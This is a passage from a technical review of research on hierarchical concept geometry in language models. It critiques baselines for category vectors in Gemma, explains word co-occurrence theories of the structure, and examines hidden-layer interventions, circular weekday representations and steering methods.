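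To separate the two, Park and colleagues fitted each vector to its own random 70% of the category's words, so a word in the child's sample might be missing from the parent's. The cosines for the original vectors stayed close to zero, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, which they call "highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space". The verb hierarchy and LLaMA-3 gave similar results.

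Park was more modest about the simplex, writing that the contribution was to give category vectors a length, from which polytopes follow naturally. The theory also predicts that each category's words gather at its corner of the simplex, but he conceded that in practice they are slightly dispersed.

One of the critics acknowledged that the new shuffling controls were much better. However, their fuller post, published after the second preprint, repeats the criticism of the plots without discussing either baseline or responding to the reply.

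### What the baselines can show

A single formula, which follows from the definition of a cosine, makes it possible to judge both baselines. Let s be the child vector's dot product with the parent vector, divided by the parent's squared length. This is the same score that Park and colleagues used for words. Then

cos(*child* − *parent*, *parent*) = (s − 1) × (length of *parent*) / (length of *child* − *parent*).

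The angle is therefore a right angle exactly when s = 1. The fitted vectors resemble simple means, for which s is the average score of the child's words on the parent vector.

A random parent has almost nothing in common with the child, so s is close to 0. The cosine is then about −0.71 if the two vectors have equal length, −0.45 if the child is twice as long and −0.89 if the parent is twice as long. These values follow from arithmetic and would be the same for nonsense categories. In a footnote to their survey, Lee and colleagues also call the contrast with random parents largely trivial, because it depends on little more than the random vector having a length. The baseline refutes the claim that high dimensionality is enough by itself, but it shows only that a child shares a component with its true parent, which can come from overlapping word lists.

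The shuffled baseline confirms that they do. The words used to fit a parent vector have an average score of exactly 1, so a random selection from them also averages about 1, which produces the right angle. This explains the result for nonsense lists without relying on what the words mean.

However, overlap guarantees the right angle only for random selections, and mammals are not a random selection of animals. Mammal words could, for example, score 1.3 on *animal* while insect words scored 0.7. In Gemma's original, unwhitened coordinates, the lists overlap just as much, yet the cosines are not close to zero. The right angle is therefore not automatic for real categories, but on its own it doesn't distinguish them from nonsense categories.

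With separate 70% samples, about 70% of the child's words also took part in the parent's fit. In the shuffled data these words average 1 and the others average 0, which gives s = 0.7. If the parent category has r times as many words as the child, the difference is √(r − 0.4) times as long as the parent vector, and the cosine is

−0.3 / √(r − 0.4).

This is −0.24 for a parent with twice as many words and −0.14 for one with five times as many, so the shuffled value of about −0.2 is what the sampling alone produces. The informative result is that the original vectors stayed near zero. This could happen only if the child's words left out of the parent's fit also scored close to 1.

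That makes the experiment less independent of the test on held-out words than it seems, because both depend on how unused words score on a category vector. Both also mainly test the parent category. For example, "animals whose names start with A to F" is an arbitrary child of *animal*, but if unused animal words score 0.9 on *animal*, it has s = 0.97 and passes the test almost as well as a real child category. The table compares the cases. In its last two rows, the parent is assumed to have three times as many words as the child.

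| Case | Child's words used in the parent's fit | s | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parent, equal lengths | None | 0 | −0.71 |
| Shuffled vectors, all words | All | 1 | 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, separate samples | 70% | 0.70 | −0.19 |
| Real parent, arbitrary child, separate samples | 70% | 0.97 | −0.06 |

The shuffled baseline can't test whether the right angle depends on the subcategory, because it makes parent and child meaningless at the same time. A control that kept the real parents and drew arbitrary children from them would test this.

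### How hard the shuffled comparison is

Held-out words scored near 1 on Gemma's real vectors and near 0 on the shuffled ones. This is the clearest difference between real and random categories, but the comparison is biased toward the real ones in two ways.

Shuffling draws from Gemma's whole vocabulary, which includes words in many languages, word fragments and pieces of computer code, while the WordNet categories contain only English words. Suppose English nouns made up 5% of the vocabulary and had an exact vector of their own. By the earlier formula, its length would be 4.6. The mean vector of 100 unrelated English nouns would contain that shared component, so a new noun would score about 0.5 on it, not 0. The critics' lists of toasters and penguins would therefore be a fairer control than shuffling. But the published comparison uses them to plot words that were used in the fit, which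 can't show how a new word would score.

Plurals and capitalised forms, already noted as a weakness of the held-out test, have a similar effect. If every noun on a nonsense list came in four forms with cosines of 0.5 to each other, a held-out form would score about 0.5 on the mean vector. If the forms were identical, the score would still be only 0.68, though the discriminant could raise it. Neither effect alone would easily produce scores near 1, but together they could account for much of the gap between the real categories and a baseline of zero. A control that shuffled English nouns among themselves, keeping all forms of a noun together, would remove both effects.

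### Which findings random categories reproduce

| Finding | Random categories |
|---|---|
| The words used in the fit stand apart from the vocabulary | Also do |
| Category vectors form a simplex | Also do |
| The parent is orthogonal to the child-parent difference, with all words in the fit | Also is |
| A random parent gives a cosine far from zero | Also does, by arithmetic |
| The parent is orthogonal to the difference, with separate samples | Is not: about −0.2 |
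| Held-out words score near 1 | Do not: near 0 after shuffling |
| Sibling categories have similar vectors | Do not: near 0 after shuffling |

Golechha and colleagues are correct about the plots and the simplices, and about the right angles when all words are used in the fit. But their broader claim that the results are trivial doesn't apply to the last three rows. The heatmap of shuffled vectors illustrates the last row: cosines between parents and children remain after shuffling because their lists still overlap, but the similarity between siblings such as *mammal* and *bird* disappears.

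High dimensions and overlapping lists are unlikely to explain that similarity, although the exact theory doesn't predict it. After the controls, the remaining finding is that related words have related vectors in Gemma, including words left out of the fit. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* argues that this could come from the statistics of text, without any mechanism in the model devoted to hierarchies.

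## Explanation from word co-occurrence in text

Words for related things tend to appear near each other, so a passage that mentions a flower is more likely than most to mention a tree. Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart argue in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (May 2026) that this tendency alone produces hierarchical geometry. Their theory concerns word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector per word from the words around it. They then check whether Gemma-2B's token vectors have the same structure.

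### Measuring which words appear together

Let P_i be the probability of word i and P_ij the probability that two nearby words are i and j. If the words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. Nava and Wyart measure the departure from this with

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)].

This number is 0 for words that appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 for words that appear together three times that often. It ranges from −2 to 2. In a simplified version of word2vec, training makes the dot product of two word vectors approximate M*_ij, so a prediction about the table of M* values is also a prediction about the vectors.

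Nava and Wyart counted word pairs in the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They kept only words that WordNet lists as nouns and counted pairs up to 16 places apart, giving closer pairs more weight. They assume that, apart from random variation, M* depends only on the number of steps d between two words in the WordNet tree. The average M* fell roughly exponentially with d, with a fitted curve of f(d) = 1.967 exp(−1.235 d).

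| Steps apart | Example | f(d) | Frequency relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird, tree | 0.014 | 1.01 |

M* fell with distance in the tree even among pairs of words whose nearest common ancestor was at the same depth. The pattern therefore arises not only because words that are close in the tree tend to share a more specific ancestor.

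In this theory, the word "animal" has a vector because it appears in the text. That vector differs from the vector for the category *animal*, which depends on all the words for animals.

### Why the broad split comes first

The seven words organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish form a hierarchy with organism at the top and two branches at each level. Their M* values form a 7 × 7 matrix. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of seven numbers, one per word, that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector provides one axis for the word vectors. Its eigenvalue is the sum of the words' squared coordinates on that axis, so the vectors spread out most along the axes with the largest eigenvalues.

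The contrast between bird and fish can be written as a vector with 1 for bird, −1 for fish and 0 for every other word. Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 for bird and −1.80 for fish. Every other word gets 0 because it is equally far from bird and fish, so their contributions cancel. The vector is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80, and so is the corresponding vector for flower and tree.

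For the contrast between plants and animals, the numbers are 0.447 for plant, 0.387 for flower and tree, the same with minus signs for animal, bird and fish, and 0 for organism. The matrix turns the entry for plant into

0.447 [f(0) − f(2)] + 2 × 0.387 [f(1) − f(3)] = 0.805 + 0.405 = 1.21,

which is 2.71 times 0.447. The first term resembles the calculation for bird and fish. The second comes from flower and tree, which are closer to plant than to animal and so reinforce the contrast. Bird and fish have no words below them to do this.

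| What the eigenvector separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish | 2.71 |
| Bird from fish | 1.80 |
| Flower from tree | 1.80 |
| Mainly organism from the four most specific words | 1.73 |

Nava and Wyart prove the same ordering for regular trees of any depth. The eigenvectors for a split come from a small matrix with one row for each level below the split. The matrix for a finer split is a corner of the matrix for a broader one, and extending a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue. This step requires only that M* depend on distance. Because M* also falls with distance, all the words on one side of a split have the same sign in its leading eigenvector.

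The plant–animal axis has the larger eigenvalue because six words contribute to its total, compared with two for the bird–fish axis. An individual word can still lie further out along the narrower axis. Bird's coordinate has size 0.64 on the plant–animal axis and 0.95 on the bird–fish axis.

The ordering is also less reliable further down the list, because random variation in the counts can mix eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close together. The plant–animal split has an eigenvalue well separated from the rest, but the bird–fish and flower–tree splits have equal eigenvalues, and another eigenvalue is only 0.07 lower. Real data may therefore show mixtures of these three eigenvectors.

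### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory beyond one example, Nava and Wyart simplified WordNet to a tree with one parent per word. They kept 11,735 words, each with a single place in the tree and a single token in Gemma's vocabulary. They then sampled regular subtrees with two branches at each node and three levels below the root, so each subtree has 15 words. They used at most 5,000 subtrees per root.

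The word2vec vectors were computed directly from the Wikipedia counts, using the 2,048 largest positive eigenvalues to match Gemma-2B's number of dimensions. The real table also has negative eigenvalues, which no set of ordinary vectors can reproduce. Discarding them left the decline with tree distance intact.

For each subtree, they compared the space spanned by the theory's first k eigenvectors with the space spanned by the data's first k. The overlap is 1 if the two spaces coincide and averages k/15 if they are unrelated. Comparing spaces avoids the problem of mixed eigenvectors, because two eigenvectors that each mix the bird–fish and flower–tree splits span the same plane as the two separate splits.

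The overlap was clearly greater than when the vectors were shuffled among all the words. This held for subtrees under "organism", under "cognition" and across the other roots. The overlap also exceeded a stricter baseline that kept each subtree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions. A different formula for the decline with distance gave similar results. Only 21 roots had enough descendants for 15-word subtrees. Because the thousands of subtrees under one root share many words, the number of roots is a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of subtrees. With seven-word subtrees there were 144 roots, and the overlap exceeded the stricter baseline for most of them.

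Gemma-2B's token vectors passed the same tests, with and without whitening. Unlike Park and colleagues' right angles, the coarse-to-fine pattern therefore doesn't depend on whitening, and finding one does not establish the other.

### Right angles from co-occurrence

The vectors for single words don't produce the right angles. In the seven-word example, the angle between the vector for "animal" and the difference "bird" minus "animal" is about 127 degrees. The result changes if a category's vector is the average of its members, so that *animal* is the average of animal, bird and fish, and *bird* is just bird. Then

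*bird* · *animal* = [f(0) + f(1) + f(2)] / 3 = 0.902,

while the squared length of *animal* is 0.947. The cosine between *animal* and *bird* − *animal* is −0.04, which corresponds to an angle of 92.5 degrees. Even without any noise, the theory gives only an approximate right angle.

This calculation alone is weak evidence that co-occurrence plays a role. If the words were entirely unrelated, with f(d) = 0 for every distance above zero, the cosine would be exactly 0, because bird is one of the words averaged to make *animal*. Nonsense categories gave right angles for the same reason.

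Nava and Wyart also ran the more demanding version, in which each category vector uses its own random 70% of the words. They applied Park and colleagues' estimator to artificial vectors whose dot products follow the fitted curve. The cosines between parents and child-parent differences were again close to zero, and shuffling the vectors among the words moved them away from it. Members left out of the fit also had larger projections onto their category vector than random words did. The artificial vectors thus reproduced the qualitative pattern in Gemma, though with more scatter. (The comparison with random parents adds little, since arithmetic alone gives those a cosine far from zero.)

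The statistical account also explains the similarity between sibling concepts. Bird and fish have a dot product of 0.166, compared with 0.014 for bird and tree. Similarity between siblings is an error in Park and colleagues' exact theory, but it follows from the main assumption of the statistical account. This is probably the strongest reason to prefer that account as a description of Gemma's vectors.

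However, the artificial vectors' dot products depend on distances in WordNet, and only the two numbers in the fitted curve come from Wikipedia. The experiment shows that similarity that declines with tree distance is enough to produce the right angles, but not that the actual, irregular co-occurrence counts would produce them. The tests of eigenvectors did use the actual counts.

### Earlier theories of how the structure arises

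The idea that networks favor broad distinctions is older than large language models. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that learns to predict the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, so its learning can be calculated exactly. They split the table of items and properties into independent patterns, one of which separates animals from plants. Each pattern has a singular value s, the equivalent of an eigenvalue for a rectangular table. Starting from very small weights of size ε, the time to learn it is about

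t = (τ/s) log(s/ε),

where τ sets the overall speed. Suppose all four items grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The singular value for animals versus plants is then √3 times the one for canary versus salmon, so the finer distinction takes about 1.7 times as long to learn, ignoring the logarithm. In the meantime, the network goes through a phase in which it increasingly predicts that salmon can fly, because it has learned about animals but not yet about birds and fish.

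Saxe and colleagues also show that a network with only one layer of weights learns all the patterns at nearly the same time, so the order of learning depends on the network as well as the data. Nava and Wyart's result is about how much the vectors spread along each axis after training, so it does not by itself predict the order of learning in a transformer.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended the argument to models that predict the next word. Its table records which words can follow which contexts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", which the model had to complete with the name of a plant. The model distinguished animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, and finer classes, such as things that live in water, emerged between the 40th and the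 200th. But their proof about timing uses squared error instead of the usual training objective, and their description of the final vectors assumes at least as many dimensions as words, whereas Gemma-2B has fewer.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied when categories emerge in larger models, using Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training. At each snapshot, they trained classifiers to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from the output token vectors. In the 160-million-parameter model, median accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 87%. All 35 categories became recognisable within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training.

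The final accuracy was still 84% when He and colleagues kept all forms of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", together in either the training set or the test set. This partly answers the worry that held-out tests succeed because of similar word forms, though it concerns a different model and method. The early timing also fits an explanation based on simple word statistics. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues found that language models first match the frequencies of single words and then, approximately, those of word pairs. But the 35 categories are not nested, so the experiment doesn't test whether broad distinctions come before fine ones.

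Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, had already proposed that models develop directions for concepts as a by-product of learning to predict words. They describe each token by a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or female, and treat a context as determining some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to someone royal, but not whether that person is female.

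There are two proposed reasons why differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" should be parallel. The first applies when the odds of male versus female don't depend on the other concepts. The log-odds formula then implies that the differences are parallel, at least along the directions that matter in contexts that leave sex open. The second is gradient descent, the usual training method. If a context rules out one sex, gradient descent pushes each difference towards the direction that best separates male contexts from female ones, which is the same for every pair.

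Jiang and colleagues assume in most of their proofs that every combination of concepts corresponds to a token, which isn't true of nested categories. Their theory explains why two-valued concepts become directions, and the work on co-occurrence adds a reason for those directions to form a tree.

### What a statistical cause does and doesn't explain

Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their results support the weaker claim that hierarchical geometry can arise without any training pressure specific to hierarchies. So finding right angles in Gemma doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for reasoning about categories.

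Moving the context vector along a direction that the animal tokens share has the same effect whether their similarity came from word counts or from something else. Park and colleagues' theorem describes what vectors must look like if this kind of control is possible. Nava and Wyart explain why training might produce vectors that roughly fit that description, so both can be right.

Statistical and functional explanations also overlap for a language model. The model is trained to predict text, and information about which words occur together improves its predictions. The geometry could therefore result from word statistics and persist because it helps with prediction. Testing whether the model uses the geometry for anything beyond raising and lowering the scores of related words requires altering the vectors during a computation.

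The tests also do not isolate co-occurrence as the cause. The theory's predictions use only tree distance, so any other source of similarity that declines with distance would fit them equally well. For example, "sofa" and "couch" could have similar vectors because they fit into the same sentences, even if writers rarely use both in one passage. A sharper test would take word pairs that are the same distance apart in WordNet but differ greatly in how often they appear together, and check whether the pairs that co-occur more have more similar vectors in Gemma. Training a small model on text with altered co-occurrence would be even more convincing.

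The theory also covers only vectors that stay the same in every sentence, such as Gemma's token vectors, and not its context vectors, which change with the surrounding text. For simplicity, the analysis gives each word a single place in the tree, but the Wikipedia counts still include the word's other meanings. Nava and Wyart leave ambiguous words in context and the training of transformers to future work. When they fed single words into Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the tree pattern in the middle layers was stronger than in the shuffled baselines but much weaker than in the output vectors.

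## Evidence from hidden layers and interventions

A model computes its context vector over dozens of layers, and each layer produces an intermediate vector, or hidden state, for every token in the text. If a model uses the fact that dolphins are mammals to answer a question, it probably does so in these layers, before it scores the possible next tokens. Experiments on hidden states can therefore test whether hierarchical structure affects a model's answers, which measurements of stored token vectors cannot. But the theory of category vectors doesn't apply directly to hidden states, because its inner product and token vectors belong to the last layer.

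### The missing inner product

Whitening works at the last layer because adding a vector to the context vector changes each logit by the same amount in every text. In a hidden layer, the change depends on the text. Let λ = F(h) be the context vector that the later layers compute from a hidden state h, with the rest of the text fixed. A small change δ in h changes the logit of token y by approximately

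γ(y)·(Jδ) = (Jᵀγ(y))·δ,

where J is the Jacobian of F, the matrix of rates at which each coordinate of λ changes with each coordinate of h. At this layer, token y therefore acts as if its vector were Jᵀγ(y), and whitening would require the covariance of these vectors, JᵀCov(γ)J. Since the later layers are not linear, J changes with h. Each text would have its own inner product, and two directions could be at right angles after one sentence but not after another.

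Researchers could instead whiten a layer with the covariance of its hidden states over a large sample of text. This would give one inner product per layer, but that inner product would depend on the sample and reflect how the hidden states are distributed rather than how they affect the output.

Names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", are easier to study in hidden layers because the hidden state at a name's last token can contain information about the whole name.

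A word's hidden state also changes with the surrounding text. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and into five others, such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of w," where w is the word. They measured how each word's hidden state shifted from the neutral sentence to each of the others. In 23 models, the size and direction of this shift varied from word to word, and the leading axis explained only 7–15% of the variance. The direction varied more for abstract words than for concrete ones. Because they studied intermediate layers, they made no claims that depend on the geometry of the token vectors.

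They conclude that no single vector captures the effect of context. But the spread they report corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees between a word's shift and the average shift, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions. A fixed vector would therefore capture much of the change but miss the part that depends on the word. They also call steering with a single vector a useful approximation.

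Words that shifted similarly in one model also tended to shift similarly in another, even though the models' vectors are not directly comparable. Hu and colleagues predicted how a word would move in one model by averaging the shifts of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that had moved similarly to it in a different model. These predictions were more accurate than predictions made with shuffled weights.

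### Learning the step from child to parent

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) avoid needing a special inner product by approximating how a model gets from a child to its parent. They use five hierarchies: locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. One path runs from Tokyo through Japan and Eastern Asia to Asia, and another from Lionel Messi through soccer player to athlete. They keep only the pairs for which the model chooses the correct parent in a multiple-choice question, so the results cover only relations that the model can identify.

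For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, the method has four steps:

1. Take the hidden state s at the last token of the child's name, and the average hidden state o over the parent's tokens in a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, these are layers 12 and 21.
2. Approximate the computation between them by a linear map, o ≈ Ws + b, where W is the average Jacobian over eight examples.
3. Run the map backwards with a pseudo-inverse of W, which uses only W's strongest dimensions. This turns o − b into a vector in the child's layer.
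4. Average these vectors over the examples that share a parent, and scale the result to length one.

The result is a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". Sakata and colleagues scale every direction to length one, which discards the length that distinguishes a category vector from a direction. They also don't measure whether a parent vector is at right angles to the difference between the child and parent vectors. Their experiments test whether information about the hierarchy has a linear form, but not whether it has the geometry that the theorem predicts.

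They evaluate the directions in two ways. For classification, they choose the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's hidden state. For intervention, they change the hidden state at the end of the child's name in every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖ (v_new − v_old),

where β sets the strength. After "Paris is part of", for example, they subtract the direction for France and add the one for Germany. The intervention succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

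To test generalization, they split each tree near the root. For locations, they learned the maps from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so good results can't come from memorizing the parents in the training data.

### Results on unseen subtrees

Sakata and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The first uses the average hidden state of a parent's children as the parent's direction. The second is a support vector machine, a linear classifier that finds the widest gap between groups. It can't predict labels it has never seen, so they included some of the test data in its training, which gave it an advantage. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

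| Domain | Accuracy: map | Accuracy: SVM | Accuracy: average | Intervention: map | Intervention: SVM | Intervention: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

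The learned map did best in every domain on both tests. For organisms, it found the correct parent 72% of the time and changed the model's preference in 57% of the interventions. These figures average over levels that differ greatly in difficulty. In the location tree, for example, guessing the right region out of five is much easier than guessing a city's country out of more than 100.

The method's answers at different levels sometimes contradict each other. It correctly placed "dolphin" under Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but then chose fish instead of mammal. It placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, but gave Eastern Asia at the next level. In the exact theory this could not happen, because the Cetacea vector contains the whole mammal vector, and a member of Cetacea would have a dot product of zero with fish. But the method learns a separate map for each level and nothing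 forces their answers to agree, so the errors may come from the method rather than from an inconsistent hierarchy inside the model.

Sakata and colleagues also compared four models on a shared set of examples. For organisms, accuracy was 0.90 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.75 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.81 in Qwen3 8B and 0.80 in Qwen3 14B. Intervention success varied much more, from 0.65 and 0.53 in the two Llama models to 0.35 in Qwen3 8B and 0.12 in Qwen3 14B. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations influencing Qwen3 14B's predictions may not be linear.

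Their own results with a different prompt make this explanation less likely. The main experiments used a multiple-choice prompt, but interventions on organisms worked much better with short sentences of the form "X is a". This table uses each model's own set of examples, so its figures differ slightly from those in the comparison above.

| Model | Multiple choice: map | Multiple choice: average | Short sentence: map | Short sentence: average |
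|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

In Qwen3 14B, success rose from 0.12 to 0.47, and simple averaging reached 0.54. An average is also a linear direction, so linear directions for organisms can influence this model's predictions. The low score of 0.12 reflects the combination of prompt and method more than how the model represents organisms.

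### What a gap between decoding and intervention means

High accuracy shows that a hidden state contains information about the parent concept but, as with any probe, it does not show that later layers respond to the direction used to read that information.

A model may use the hierarchy even if interventions often fail. The intervention may be too weak, or strong enough to disrupt the computation, or the model may get the same information from another token.

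A successful intervention is stronger evidence, but the criterion here is lenient because the target category only has to become more likely than the one it replaces. Suppose the model initially gives mammal a probability of 0.6, reptile 0.3 and fish 0.1. An intervention meant to replace mammal with fish counts as a success if it changes these to 0.1 for mammal, 0.7 for reptile and 0.2 for fish, even though the model's answer is now reptile.

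The intervention also differs from the one in the theory, where a push towards "mammal" makes words such as "dog" and "whale" more likely to come next. Sakata and colleagues instead change how the model represents an animal already mentioned in its input, so that the model outputs a different category for that animal. Their results show that linear directions can affect which category a model assigns to something, but not that the same directions control which members of a category it produces.

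The gap between classification accuracy and intervention success was largest when they learned a map in one domain and applied it to another. Classification often remained fairly accurate, but interventions succeeded far less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. The parts of the hidden state that affect the answer therefore seem to differ between domains, even if some of the information that identifies a parent is shared.

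### Subspaces for different domains

Sakata and colleagues varied how many dimensions the pseudo-inverse could use. Performance peaked at roughly 150–250 dimensions, in models whose hidden states have 3,072 to 5,120. Subspaces from different domains overlapped less than subspaces from the same domain, which fits the poor transfer of interventions between domains.

These numbers measure how many dimensions the method needs, which may be more than the hierarchy itself occupies. After filtering, the organism data for Llama 3.1 8B had six broad groups, divided into 48 narrower ones. In the theory's direct sum, the contrasts among these groups would occupy 47 dimensions, but the chosen map for this model used 160. The extra dimensions could carry other information about organisms or compensate for errors in the linear approximation.

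Although the subspaces differ, Sakata and colleagues argue that the hierarchies inside them have a similar shape. In their plots, the directions for parents cluster by branch, such as Africa or Asia, and spread out by depth within each branch. To compare shapes without matching individual points, they used persistent homology, which tracks how clusters merge and loops appear as points are connected at increasing distances. The average difference between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and ordinary text, such as film reviews.

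In this comparison, the vectors for ordinary text came directly from the hidden layer, while those for the hierarchies were also passed through the inverse map, averaged and scaled to length one. Persistent homology based on ordinary distances is sensitive to scale, so the extra processing could itself make the hierarchical domains look alike. Applying the same steps to a shuffled hierarchy would be a fairer control.

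### Days of the week

Some concepts have structure that a set of yes-or-no directions doesn't capture. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a representation with several dimensions reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into simpler parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude are independent parts, and dog breeds could be parts that never occur together, if each breed has its own direction. Mammal, bird and fish would also be reducible by this definition, so they are not a counterexample to using binary features for categories.

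Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. On a circle of radius one, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday, whereas the corners of a regular simplex are all the same distance apart. Seven yes-or-no directions can identify the day, but they can't represent which days are neighbors unless some of the directions are more similar than others. The exact theory leaves out this kind of similarity, just as it leaves out the similarity between mammals and birds.

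However, a circle doesn't rule out seven independent directions for the days of the week. Seven points can span six dimensions, and the circle appears in two of them, so the days can still differ along the other four. If the similarity of two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, the days will typically form a circle along the two axes with the most variation, for the same reason that tree-shaped similarity gives axes that separate plants from animals.

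Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether the models use the circle. They moved the hidden state for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the hidden state with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. Later layers therefore use the information about the day that the circle carries.

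A circular representation of months can affect a model's answer even if the model doesn't compute that answer by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which also represents months in a circle. When asked which month is six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying part of the hidden state from the month question into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of such cases, the model produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, and it never produced a month. The model uses the circle at the word "August" to identify the starting month, but it uses a different representation for the addition.

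The circle also doesn't seem to represent a continuous quantity. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the representation of Monday towards Tuesday, which suggested that points between the days stand for times of day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that clock times shift a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving Llama 3.1 8B's representation halfway to the next day changed its predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

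As prompts became less definite about which of two days they meant, the representation moved towards the center of the circle, usually staying aligned with one of the days rather than moving into the gap between them. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hidden state around the circle in equal steps, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Part of this pattern comes from the scores of the weekday names, but a weaker version remained after they removed those names from the output. The days look more like seven separate categories arranged in a circle than points on a continuous scale.

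In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the representation of a given day of the week considerably, but they shifted all seven days in much the same way. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius. Hu and colleagues found that context shifts words differently, but they compared words from across the vocabulary. The differences between closely related words, such as the days of the week, may be more stable than the words' positions. If the same is true of mammals and birds, contrasts between sibling categories would be easier to use in hidden layers than a single vector for "animal".

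### What should stay fixed

The most direct test of the theory would be to add a category vector, such as the one for *animal*, to many context vectors and check whether the model's choices within the category stay the same. No one appears to have published such a test.

The plant-versus-animal calculations on Gemma's stored vectors give part of the answer for the last layer. But they concern a contrast between two parent categories, not a single category vector, and they don't show how quantities such as P(mammal | animal) change in real contexts, where one or two words may have most of the probability.

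The closest experiment on real contexts is in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B along binary contrasts, such as the base form of a verb versus its third-person form, and measured the effect on all other outputs. Simply adding the direction often moved probability to unrelated words. After "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", steering meant to change "maintain" to "maintains" temporarily made "to" much more likely. In an image-text model, steering from cat to dog made a picture of both animals the top result partway through.

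Their alternative, dual steering, chooses each small step Δλ by solving

Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = ε β,

where β is the direction of a probe for the concept, ε is a small number, and the covariance weights each token by its current probability. Whitening uses one covariance for the whole vocabulary, whereas this one changes with the context. Among the changes that produce a given probe score, dual steering finds the one that alters the overall output distribution least. In the experiments, it preserved unrelated outputs better than simple addition did. Simple addition sometimes worked well too, especially when the direction was the average difference between contexts with and without the concept.

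These results don't show that adding an exact category vector would fail. Suppose β is the average animal vector minus the average non-animal vector in the current context, and an exact animal vector v exists. The dot product of v with each animal vector is the same constant, and with each non-animal vector it is zero, so Cov[γ | λ]v is proportional to β. Dual steering would then move the context vector along v, as adding v would. The two methods differ when the probe is not the category vector or when no exact category vector exists.

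In hidden layers, one has to run the model to measure how an intervention affects other choices. Using the hierarchies of Sakata and colleagues, one could push the representation of an unfamiliar name from "scientist" towards "athlete" and measure whether the odds of "soccer player" versus "golfer" stay the same. Their published results don't test this because they compare only the old parent category with the new one.

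## Evidence from sparse autoencoders

In the experiments on token vectors and hidden states, researchers picked the categories first and then looked for their directions. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a large sample of a model's activations, without giving it a list of animals, and only afterwards inspect which concepts its vectors match. If one vector matched "animal" and another matched the step from "animal" to "mammal", WordNet's word lists could not explain those matches.

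### How a sparse autoencoder works

For an activation h, a part called the encoder computes a list of non-negative numbers,

z = ReLU(Wh + c),

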